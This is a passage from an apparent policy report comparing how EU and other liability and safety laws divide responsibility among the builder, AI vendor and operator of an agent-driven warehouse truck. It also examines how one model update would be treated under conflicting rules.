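| Scheme | Who holds the duty before sale | Who holds it after configuration | What moves the line | Who holds the records | What each party is led to do |
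|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving behaviour | Builder | Builder for changes it should have foreseen; operator as employer | What was foreseeable at sale, and which limits the builder locked | The truck stores them, and authorities can demand them | Builder locks limits; vendor disclaims safety functions; operator loses flexibility |
| Machinery Regulation, substantial modification | Builder | Builder, or the firm that modifies the truck | An unforeseen change that needs certain new protection | Builder keeps the original file; modifier must write its own | Builder permits few configurations; vendor asks customers to approve updates; operator avoids changes or leaves them undocumented |
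| AI Act after 2026 | Builder, under rules the Commission has yet to write | Operator, mainly as employer | Whether the AI is a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment | Builder, for the logs it controls | Builder seeks reports through contracts; vendor shares what its contract requires; operator has little reason to report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Builder, and vendor if its agent is a product | The same firms during the support period; operator decides when to install updates | Whether a hosted agent is part of a product; whether a modifier supplies the product to others | Builder and vendor for vulnerabilities; operator for the orders | Vendor hosts the agent or restricts connections; builder isolates the agent; operator keeps useful connections |
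| Shared-responsibility models | Vendor, for the service | Operator, for settings, permissions and instructions | The type of service, and the vendor's changes to its own list | Split between vendor and operator | Vendor adds settings and warnings; operator has to find the gaps |
| Product Liability Directive | Builder and vendor | Both, for software they control; operator only after a substantial modification | Control over updates | Builder and vendor, subject to court orders | Vendor tests updates; builder narrows the permitted range; insured operator has less reason for care |
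| Road vehicles | Authorised firm; in Florida, the carmaker | Firm while the system drives, user after a handover; in Florida, both at once | A timed handover; in Florida, the jury's view of each side's conduct | Authorised firm, which must answer the government; in Florida, mainly Tesla | Firm designs safe handovers; in Florida, carmaker has a reason to restrict misuse it can see |

EU rules on compensating an injured visitor fall somewhere between the rules in the example. The builder and vendor owe the full amount if their product was defective, even if the operator was careless. Both sides have a reason to act if national law lets the builder and vendor recover the money from a careless operator, but otherwise the operator has much less reason. If the truck was not defective and nobody was careless, the visitor bears the loss, whereas the manufacturer would pay under Guerra and colleagues'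 rule.

An employee is worse off in a country where the law protects the employer from claims. The builder and vendor may then be unable to recover anything from the employer, which is close to the case in which the vendor always pays. The yearly probability of the accident would be 3% instead of 1%. Workplace inspections and higher insurance premiums could offset part of this increase.

Combining shared-responsibility lists with low caps comes closer to making the operator always pay. The effect on the vendor's incentives is worse than in the example if the operator cannot afford to pay and injured people cannot sue the vendor directly.

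If the law required both precautions and inspectors could check them, the total would be €28,000 even if neither firm could pay any compensation. Shavell favours regulation where firms cannot pay or victims are unlikely to sue, and liability where firms know more than the state about what their precautions cost and achieve. By that reasoning, the law should require the builder to lock the slow zone, since the lock is cheap and easy to inspect. Liability is suited to decisions that only the warehouse can judge, such as how fast to drive on a crowded night, but only if the warehouse can be made to pay.

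According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures among all the firms behind an agent. It adds that a person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The British Act deliberately allocates liability, but only for road vehicles and mainly between one authorised firm and the user. Reed and colleagues would divide regulatory responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different firms. In Change B, the manager controlled the slow zone, but the builder could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

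### One update under several laws

The schemes conflict most clearly over Change E, the overnight model update. Suppose the Cyber Resilience Act already applies in full, and the new model fixes a known weakness to planted text but also makes the trucks corner faster. Under the Act, the vendor and builder should deliver the fix without delay, but the Machinery Regulation gives the builder a reason to test the new cornering on its trucks first, which takes time.

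If the builder provides for such updates in its risk assessment, the vendor does not become the manufacturer, but the builder is liable for any defect an update introduces. The builder cannot easily ban the updates instead, because it would still have to deal with the agent's weaknesses.

The operator must choose between trucks that may corner too fast and an agent that stays open to a known attack. A contract can reduce the conflict by having the vendor send each model to the builder first, with a deadline for the builder's tests. The operator would disconnect the order system until the tests are finished, which would slow the warehouse for a few days. The contract should specify who bears that cost, or the operator will be tempted to leave the system connected.

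### Predictions and observed behaviour

Most effects in the table's last column are predictions, because the main EU laws do not fully apply yet. Guerra and colleagues say their own rule cannot yet be observed in practice and that they can offer only theoretical conjectures about it.

Companies' observed behaviour in neighbouring fields only partly fits the models. Snowflake and Replit probably made their products safer to protect their reputations, a motive the example leaves out. If a collision cost the vendor €400,000 in lost sales, testing would be worth €10,000 a year to it even without any compensation to pay. Tesla's conduct before the Florida crash fits less well with the idea that a manufacturer will use its data to control misuse, because Tesla recorded the driver's repeated misuse but did little to stop it.

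*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also reports an observed shift of blame, but among mock jurors rather than in firms or real courts. The caps in vendors' standard contracts are real, as are insurers' AI exclusions. We don't know whether vendors test less because of the caps, since outsiders rarely see how much they test.

Car accidents give some reason to doubt that liability changes behaviour much. Shavell suggests that drivers are careful mainly because they fear injury or prosecution, and that much of the litigation over accidents may be a waste. By the estimates he cites, the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Unlike a driver, though, a warehouse manager who raises the trucks' speed usually doesn't risk being injured by them.
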